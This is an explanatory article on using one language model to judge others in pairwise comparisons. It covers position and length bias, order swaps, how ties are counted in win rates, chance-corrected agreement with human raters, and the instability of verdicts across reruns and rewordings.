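# Using one language model to judge others in pairwise comparisons: reliability, multiple judges and human checks

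## How one language model is used to compare two others

Developers of language models often need to know which of two models better answers open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a theorem to a child. These requests have no answer key, so developers often give the prompt and both answers to a third language model, the judge, and ask it to pick the better one. This is called a pairwise comparison. The judge's verdict on each pair is the first answer, the second answer or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. Developers repeat this over a few hundred prompts to calculate a model's win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks its answer.

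The practice spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to act as judge. Others use a fine-tuned judge, which is a model trained specifically to evaluate answers. Auto-J and PandaLM are two early examples, both from 2023.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows the steps. The prompt asks about business etiquette in Japan. Two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B, each answer with a list of tips on greetings, business cards, punctuality and gifts. The judge, GPT-4, receives a single text containing its instructions, the prompt, and the two answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard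 the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It must write a short explanation and then end with a code for A, B or a tie, which a program can extract.

GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's answer over Vicuna's when GPT-3.5's came first, but chose Vicuna's when the order was reversed. Both times, it described the answer it chose as more detailed.

Judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position. To address this, developers use an order swap, in which the judge compares each pair a second time with the answers in the opposite order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. They treated conflicting verdicts as a tie, so the Japan question would be a tie. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, report that developers widely use the same rule when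 judges produce training data for other models.

Some evaluators instead average the two runs, as in *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, and *Before the Action* (2026). In the latter, the judge chooses among five grades, from a clear win to a clear loss, worth 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 of a win. If the judge favors one answer in the first run and the other equally strongly in the second, averaging gives each answer half a win, the same as a tie that counts as half. The two rules give different results when the judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Averaging then gives that answer three quarters of a win, while the stricter rule gives it half.

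Judging each pair of answers only once, with the two answers in random order, takes less computation. Over many prompts, any bias toward one position then affects both models about equally, but each verdict is still just as biased.

Ties can also result from errors. In *LaoBench*, if the program still cannot read the judge's verdict after one retry, it records a tie. A tie in a results table may therefore mean that the judge rated the answers equal, that its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped, or that it did not follow the output format.

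Pairwise comparison can distinguish between answers that would get the same score if the judge rated each one separately, for example on a scale of 1 to 10. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers in a pair the same score about 67% of the time. When it compared the same pairs directly, it tied on 3.9%. But separate scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and sixty make 1,770. Developers who want direct comparison without judging every pair usually compare each model with one fixed baseline.

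### Win rates and the treatment of ties

Say a model wins W pairs, loses L and ties T, with N = W + L + T. Its win rate is then

- W / (W + L) if the evaluator drops ties,
- (W + T/2) / N if a tie counts as half a win,
- W / N if a tie counts as a loss.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties dropped | Ties as half | Ties as losses |
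|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57.1% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Model Y | 48 | 42 | 10 | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.0% |

X leads under the first two rules, and Y leads by eight points under the third.

All of these conventions are in use. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, has treated a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives this rule as a formula, and *LaoBench* also follows it. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores without using a judge, counts a tie as a win for neither side. Under that rule, the two sides' win rates may not add up to 100%, so a model can be ahead with a win rate of 45%.

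A fourth convention adds ties to wins. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts compared models' work with that of a professional. They judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better, so the professional won outright on the other 52.4%. The public GDPval leaderboard sensibly gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

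When evaluators compare many language models in pairs, they often fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. It assigns each language model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i / (π_i + π_j). The basic version doesn't allow ties, so evaluators must either count each tie as half a win for both models or extend the Bradley–Terry model to include the probability of a tie.

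### What the numbers decide, and why judges replaced raters

Leaderboard rankings depend on such verdicts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company ranks models. Version 5.0.1 of its index gives a 15% weight to AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects. The AA-Briefcase rating comes partly from judges' pairwise verdicts on analysis and presentation. A benchmark for generated video, which is not part of the index, uses a single judge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

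Research papers also base claims on language model judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, extracted the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of papers used a language model as judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation, which was down from 51%. The figures for language models include judges that score single answers. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human evaluation.

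The third use is in model development. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, note that a benchmark may fail to separate very similar models, such as checkpoints, the saved states of one training run. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used simulated verdicts both to train models and to compare the training methods.

Developers adopted language-model judges mostly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 simulated comparisons at $6, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark built by Li and Chiang's team, compares a model with a baseline on 500 prompts, judging each pair of answers in both orders, and the 1,000 judgments cost about $20. Human raters also take longer as the work they compare gets better. The experts in *GDPval* needed more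 than an hour per comparison on average, which is too long for a team to wait every time it saves a checkpoint.

### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena study

A cheap judge is useful only if its verdicts resemble those of the people it replaces, and Zheng and colleagues provided the evidence that persuaded the field on this point. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. GPT-4 then judged every pair of answers in both orders. Fifty-eight human raters, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also drew 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions.

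They measured agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters, human or model, give the same verdict. These are the results for GPT-4 as a pairwise judge, with the MT-Bench rows covering the first question of each pair of turns:

| Raters compared | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human expert, MT-Bench | 85% | 66% |
| Two human experts, MT-Bench | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |
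| Two raters choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. These exclusions removed more than a third of the votes, leaving 859 of 1,343. With all votes included, agreement was 66%, slightly higher than between two humans. On follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time by the same measure, about as often as humans agreed with each other (67%).

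Leaving out ties can make a judge look much more accurate. In a later test in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Google's open model Gemma was asked to pick the more relevant of two text passages. It was right on 50% of all pairs, or on 89% once the researchers removed the 44% it had declared ties. Both figures are correct, but only the first measures how often the judge gives a usable verdict.

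GPT-4 agreed with humans more often than humans agreed with each other, and Zheng and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement on this question is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat the human–human figure by siding with the majority, which takes no better judgment than the majority's. A more demanding comparison is with the agreement between the human majority and a single human, which was 90% on first questions without ties, five points above GPT-4's figure.

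The averages also mix easy pairs with hard ones. With ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models far apart. A judge isn't needed to distinguish models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. A developer choosing between two checkpoints is comparing similar models, so the 70% figure is more relevant, and random guessing would give 50%. *AlpacaFarm* also found low agreement when ties were not allowed. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. These figures may be so low because the project collected its preference data on pairs of answers from the same model.

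### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters can agree often without either of them looking closely at the answers, if one verdict is far more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. For each possible verdict, the two raters' shares are multiplied together, and p_e is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

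Take two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, with no ties.

- If both prefer model A on half the pairs and model B on the other half, p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.
- If both prefer model A on 85% of pairs, p_e = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / 0.255 ≈ 0.22.

In the lopsided case, a judge that always named model A, without reading anything, would agree with either rater on 85% of pairs. That is higher than the 80% agreement between the two raters themselves, but the judge's kappa with either rater would be 0.

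In pairwise comparison, the correction works as described above only if the analyst codes verdicts by model. If the analyst codes them as "first answer" or "second answer" and the order is random, the same verdicts split about 50/50 and kappa returns to 0.60, even though the raters have not changed.

The same arithmetic makes the near-perfect agreement on unequal models less impressive. If GPT-4 and the humans each prefer the stronger model on 95% of pairs, they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone. The arithmetic also corrects for the different random baselines in the two columns of the MT-Bench table. With those baselines as p_e, the 85% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.70 and the 66% becomes 0.49, so ties cause disagreement that the lower baseline doesn't account for.

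Agreement can remain high after correcting for chance. In *MKA* (2026), an automated grader and human experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 96.2% of criteria, compared with 57.6% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.91. However, they were judging single deliverables, and the experts were nearly unanimous. Preferences between two essays are seldom so clear.

Agreement figures may also be calculated with different formulas. Patwardhan and colleagues code a win, a tie and a loss as 1, 0.5 and 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the distance between two raters' codes, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Two raters choosing at random among the three verdicts would reach 56% agreement on that measure, but 33% on the one Zheng and colleagues used. The *GDPval* grader's 66% agreement with experts is therefore much closer to chance than GPT-4's 66% on MT-Bench.

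### Consistency and validity

Consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when only the order of the answers, the wording or the random sampling changes. Validity is how well its verdicts track what the developer wants to measure, such as human preference or correctness. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, even though it would measure only length.

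When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's instructions, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same after the order of the two answers was swapped rose from 65% to 77.5% on a set of deliberately similar answers. But its agreement with humans on MT-Bench hardly changed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gave seven judges two tests. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Where judges scored at least 0.90 on the first test, their scores were 0.945 on that test and only 0.319 on the second, so their verdicts were stable partly because they missed changes that mattered.

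Agreement with people is better evidence of validity than consistency is, but surface features also influence human votes. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes on the same pairs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have to assess validity separately for each use of a judge. On that view, the 85% agreement from 2023 supports using GPT-4 as a stand-in for graduate students' preferences among six chatbots of that year, but a developer who wants to know which of two models is correct more often needs a different test.

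## Verdicts that change with answer order, repetition and wording

The order in which two answers appear doesn't affect their quality. If a judge prefers one answer and then prefers the other after they are swapped, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. The same is true when a judge gives different verdicts on identical prompts, or when a harmless rewording of the instructions changes the winner. Because these errors can be detected without human labels, consistency is easy to measure, and researchers have measured it for dozens of judges.

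### Swapping the two answers

An early and stark demonstration came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They took answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT (at that time GPT-3.5) and a weaker open model, Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then acted as judges, scoring both answers in a pair out of 10, with the higher score winning. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the result changed:

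| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Results that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 66 when it came second. GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer. Both judges were biased even though their prompts included an instruction not to let the order affect them.

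Answer order matters most when the answers are close in quality. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 changed only 4 of its 80 verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca, whose answers differed a lot in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also found that, for texts teachers had compared for ease of reading, most of the order effects occurred in pairs that were close in the teachers' ranking.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a benchmark called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, and SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match. A win in one order and a tie in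 the other counts as a mismatch.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose judges, had mismatched verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat's rates were 14.3% and 43.6%. According to the paper's abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the paper's results support that figure only for Gemini. When a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts from one model, the pairs are like the hard ones.

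Feng and colleagues also gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate students, whose verdicts differed between the two answer orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and don't show that people are less consistent than Gemini, which was compared only with itself.

SAGE's other measure is how many of a judge's verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking of the six answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, the average is 4.08 out of 30. Mismatched pairs explain nearly all of this, because a quarter of the 15 pairs are mismatched and each needs at least one change, which makes at least 3.75 changes. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, therefore add little. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation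 of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that they are rare. Among sets of three summaries on which a judge's choices all survived the order swap, at most 1.7% were circular.

Newer judges are better on average, but the improvement is uneven. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured order effects for 16 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. When the order of the answers was swapped, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct verdicts. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those judges might behave differently with it on.

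Judges can become sensitive to answer order again when the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders, and therefore a different answer each time, on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% of pairs in another. A flip rate measured on one set of answers doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

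### Flips without a lean, and leans that change sides

A judge can change many verdicts when the answers are swapped without favouring either position overall. Norman and colleagues measured this preference as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. But a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first on 20 pairs and whichever comes second on another 20 would score zero on this measure, even though its verdicts on all 40 pairs are worthless.

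Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at similar lengths, and four judges had to pick the better summary in each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The study counted reversals that favoured the first position separately from those that favoured the second. When the article came after the summaries, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. It therefore had almost no overall preference for either position, even though it reversed nearly a quarter of its choices.

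DeepSeek V3.1 favoured the first or second summary depending on where the article was placed. With the article before the summaries, it picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article after them, it picked the first in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

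The size of the lean also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. Norman and colleagues found only a slight lean, 0.041, for the same model on MT-Bench. A statement like "this judge favours the first answer" therefore needs to specify the prompt and the task.

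### Running the same prompt again

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A judge given the same prompt twice can therefore write a different explanation and reach a different verdict the second time.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same 761 MT-Bench pairs three times each. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B, all below the 0.8 that researchers usually expect of raters. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of pairs.

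Three runs can show that a verdict is unstable, but not how unstable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each comparison 50 times, using 29 questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The flip rate, or the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge gave the same verdict in nearly every run on many questions and was close to random on a few. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts. The test was deliberately hard, as both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers from run to run, so some of these flips may be order effects.

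How many runs does a stable verdict need? Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

- A single run matched 86.6% of the time.
- Three runs were enough for about 90%.
- Eleven runs were enough for 95%.

These averages include the easy questions. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, the judges needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%. The abstract gives 15 runs as the requirement for high-variance questions but omits that 15 runs reach only 90%. The target is also the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge picks each answer about half the time, more runs will eventually produce a winner by a narrow margin, but "tie" would describe the judge's verdicts better.

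An alternative is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. This lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured on a larger scale how often verdicts still change when the model version is fixed and the temperature is zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 pairs from Arena-Hard ten times each. Two runs disagreed on a pair about 5% of the time on average, and the verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of pairs. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed only 0.13% of the time on the same benchmark, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed 9.7% of the time on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Ayyagari suspects the cloud servers, because the requests a server processes together can affect both rounding errors and which parts of the model handle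 a request. The experiment did not test these explanations. Most of this noise averages out in a leaderboard, but not when verdicts are used individually, for instance as training data.

These percentages are calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly. If one of ten runs gives a different verdict from the rest, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10%, while Ayyagari's is 20% because 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. Haldar and Hockenmaier's figure for Qwen depends only on whether all the runs agree, which becomes less likely with every run added.

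Voting over several runs may also make verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on a different task, judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero, which switches off random sampling, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and they conclude that this hurts performance. But those losses are no larger than the ordinary spread between runs, so the evidence against temperature zero is weaker than the evidence for voting.

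### Rewording the instructions

To test the effect of wording, an evaluator keeps the answers fixed, rewords the instructions without changing what they ask for, and counts how many verdicts change. Yagubyan compared a prompt that opens by calling the model "an impartial judge" with one that asks for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions. Each judge saw ten questions 20 times under each version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the majority of 20 runs on a nearly even question can change even with the same wording.

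Zarei and colleagues ran 2,400 comparisons for each judge and layout under two sets of instructions, one that allowed a verdict of "Equal" and one that required a winner. Among the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner under both, between 10% and 24% of the winners changed. Two of the four judges don't produce exactly the same output each time at temperature zero, so rerunning them would account for some of these changes even if the instructions stayed the same.

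Adding the new option changed DeepSeek V3.1's other verdicts, even though the judge almost never chose it. With the article first, it chose the option on only 1 of 1,200 pairs, but the share of its verdicts that went to the first summary rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, and the share of pairs with mismatched verdicts rose from 53% to 70%.

In apparent contrast, Feng and colleagues found in SAGE that one small Qwen model's overall rate of inconsistency hardly changed across several prompts. Changing the temperature also made little difference. But both findings concern only the overall rate. A judge can be inconsistent on 39% of pairs under each of two prompts even if the inconsistent pairs differ and it picks different winners on the rest.

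Some changes to the instructions help. In 2023, many prompts asked for the scores before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence them. When Wang and colleagues asked for the explanation first, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. With 80 questions, that is about three more matching verdicts for GPT-4 and six or seven for ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues had the judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair of answers. This cut mismatched verdicts on the hard version of SAGE from 42.7% to 35.8%, which suggests that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next.

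Since wording can change this many verdicts, evaluators should fix the judge's prompt before they see any results, and publish it. Otherwise they can try several reasonable prompts and keep the one that favours their own model.

### What an order swap repairs and what it costs

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts and must pick a winner each time. On 60 prompts it picks the same model whichever answer comes first, choosing X on 36 and Y on 24. On the other 40, it can't distinguish the two answers and picks the first one.

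X wins 76 of the 100 pairs if its answer always comes first and 36 if it always comes second. With a random order, X wins about 56, typically give or take three, depending on how often its answer comes first on the 40 unclear pairs. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the judge's preference for the first answer and removes the chance variation from random ordering. X then has 36 wins, 24 losses and 40 ties. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is 56%, halfway between 36% and 76%.

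The most visible cost is that the evaluator pays for 200 judgments instead of 100. The other cost is easier to miss. Very different judges can produce the same 36 wins, 24 losses and 40 ties:

| What the judge does when unsure | Settled preferences | Unsure pairs | Result after the order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer | 36 for X, 24 for Y | 40 | 36 wins, 24 losses, 40 ties |
| Declares a tie, if allowed | 36 for X, 24 for Y | 40 | 36 wins, 24 losses, 40 ties |
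| Picks at random | 16 for X, 4 for Y | 80 | 36 wins, 24 losses, 40 ties on average |

The guessing judge has a real preference on only 20 pairs and guesses on the other 80. Its two guesses conflict on 40 of those pairs, which become ties. On the other 40 they agree by chance, 20 times on X and 20 times on Y, so they count as consistent verdicts and are scored as wins. If the evaluator drops the ties, X's win rate is 60% in every row, although the guessing judge's real preferences favour X by four to one.

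More detailed reporting would tell these judges apart. Zarei and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini, with the article first and "Equal" allowed, show how much a single tie column can hide:

- The same summary won in both orders on 48.2% of pairs.
- Different summaries won in the two orders on 12.8%.
- The judge picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other on 26.4%.
- It declared a tie in both orders on the remaining 12.6%.

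Under the rule that a summary wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, 51.8% of these pairs are ties. The judge consistently called the summaries equal on fewer than a quarter of them. Averaging the two runs would keep some of the information that this rule discards.

A low rate of mismatched verdicts can also be misleading, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have no mismatches but would be useless for choosing between models. Zarei and colleagues reduced mismatches by 44% to 65% when they allowed ties and had the judge analyse each summary separately before comparing the two on criteria such as fluency and informativeness. But the judge then declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of these comparisons, and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%.

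### Why repetition leaves a lean in place

Rerunning a comparison in the same order can't replace swapping the order, because reruns don't remove the advantage of coming first. Let s be the probability that the judge would pick X's answer if position had no effect, and let b be the amount that coming first adds to that probability. The judge then picks X with probability s + b when X comes first and s − b when X comes second. The average over the two orders is s. Reruns with X first only give a more precise estimate of s + b.

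If s = 0.45 and b = 0.15, the judge slightly favours Y but is also biased towards the first answer. With X first, a single run picks X 60% of the time. A majority vote picks X 75% of the time over 11 independent runs and 98% of the time over 101, so repetition makes the wrong verdict almost certain. A single run at temperature zero can have the same effect, since a judge that outputs its verdict directly would always choose X, the more probable option.

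Norman and colleagues found judges that gave nearly identical verdicts when rerun but were strongly biased by answer order, which rerunning alone would not have revealed. At temperature zero, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges they tested for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest bias.

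Swapping the order of the answers stops a judge's lean towards one position from favouring either model, but it can't recover a preference that the lean has hidden. If the judge always picks the first answer, each model averages one half over both orders, whichever answer the judge would otherwise have preferred.

When the number of runs is fixed, it makes sense to split them between the two orders. Wang and colleagues compared six runs in one randomly chosen order with three runs in each order. With the split, agreement with the human majority rose from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. These gains amount to only one to three verdicts on 80 questions, so the algebra is a better reason to split the runs than this experiment. Neither method reduces a preference for longer answers.

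## Systematic preferences of a single judge

A judge that favours long answers will favour them whichever answer comes first, and on every rerun. Swapping the order and rerunning also won't reveal that a judge favours text from related models or can't spot the mistake in a proof. To find such errors, an evaluator has to compare the verdicts with something else, such as other judges' verdicts, human votes, a known correct answer, or the verdict on a copy of the answer changed in one respect.

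Developers still run into these problems. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance from October in which Google tells developers to check whether judges prefer longer answers and give higher scores to related models.

### Why longer answers win

Longer answers often contain more useful material, which evaluators often ask for. Under the MT-Bench instructions, GPT-4 had to consider detail but disregard length, which is hard to do. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to add words without adding content.

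In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original list. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

Newer judges differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the preference for expanded answers on a scale where zero is neutral. A Llama model and two Gemini models favoured the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat favoured the shorter version at −0.12. Expanding an answer can also improve it, so Soumik added pairs in which one answer was cut off before the end. All five judges preferred the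 complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so Claude's preference for shorter answers evidently doesn't extend to incomplete ones.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of its four judges favoured longer answers and the fourth, Skywork, did not. A correction estimated for one judge therefore can't simply be reused for another.

A judge with no average preference for longer or shorter answers may still be sensitive to length. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, in which changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time. If about as many reversals favour the shorter answer as the longer one, they cancel out in an average like Soumik's. Some reversals may also be run-to-run noise, or correct responses to a rewrite that changed the answer's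 quality.

### The win rate at equal length

The best-known correction for length bias comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model with a fixed baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate against its own normal answers of 22.9% when told to write concisely and 64.3% when told to write at length.

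Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts on one model's answers:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's advantage over the baseline when length has no effect. The second term accounts for length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers to a prompt, s is the standard deviation of d across prompts, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer ten times as long gets little more credit than one three times as long. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ allows the model's advantage to grow or shrink with difficulty.

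Setting the length term to zero in the fitted regression and averaging the predicted probabilities over all prompts gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose the model is as good as the baseline (θ = 0) and φ = 0.6, ignoring prompt difficulty. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ 0.46. The predicted chance of a win is then 61%, compared with 50% when the length term is zero.

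In the test with concise and verbose instructions, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. The concise answers still lost after the correction, perhaps because some left out things the prompt asked for.

That possibility is also the main objection to the method. People prefer longer answers too, often for good reasons. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, human raters chose the longer answer in 64% of pairs and its GPT-4 judge did so in 68%. On those figures, people share most of the judge's preference for longer answers, and only the small excess counts as error if human preference is the standard. Human raters may also be wrong when answers are judged on correctness. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) warn that on difficult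 questions raters may favour an answer because it seems more plausible or is longer.

The regression can't separate these cases. Suppose a model writes longer answers on some prompts because it includes a step that the baseline leaves out, and the judge prefers those answers because of the step. Since the longer answers win more often, the regression includes the step's effect in φ, and the correction then removes it. Evaluators should therefore report both the raw and corrected win rates. A large gap between them means that length is associated with many of the wins, and developers can read a sample of those answers to find out whether the extra text was useful.

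### Recognising its own text, or preferring familiar text

A judge often has to compare its own answer with another model's. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) call it self-preference when a model scores its own text higher than text that human raters consider equally good. They asked whether the model does this because it recognises the text as its own.

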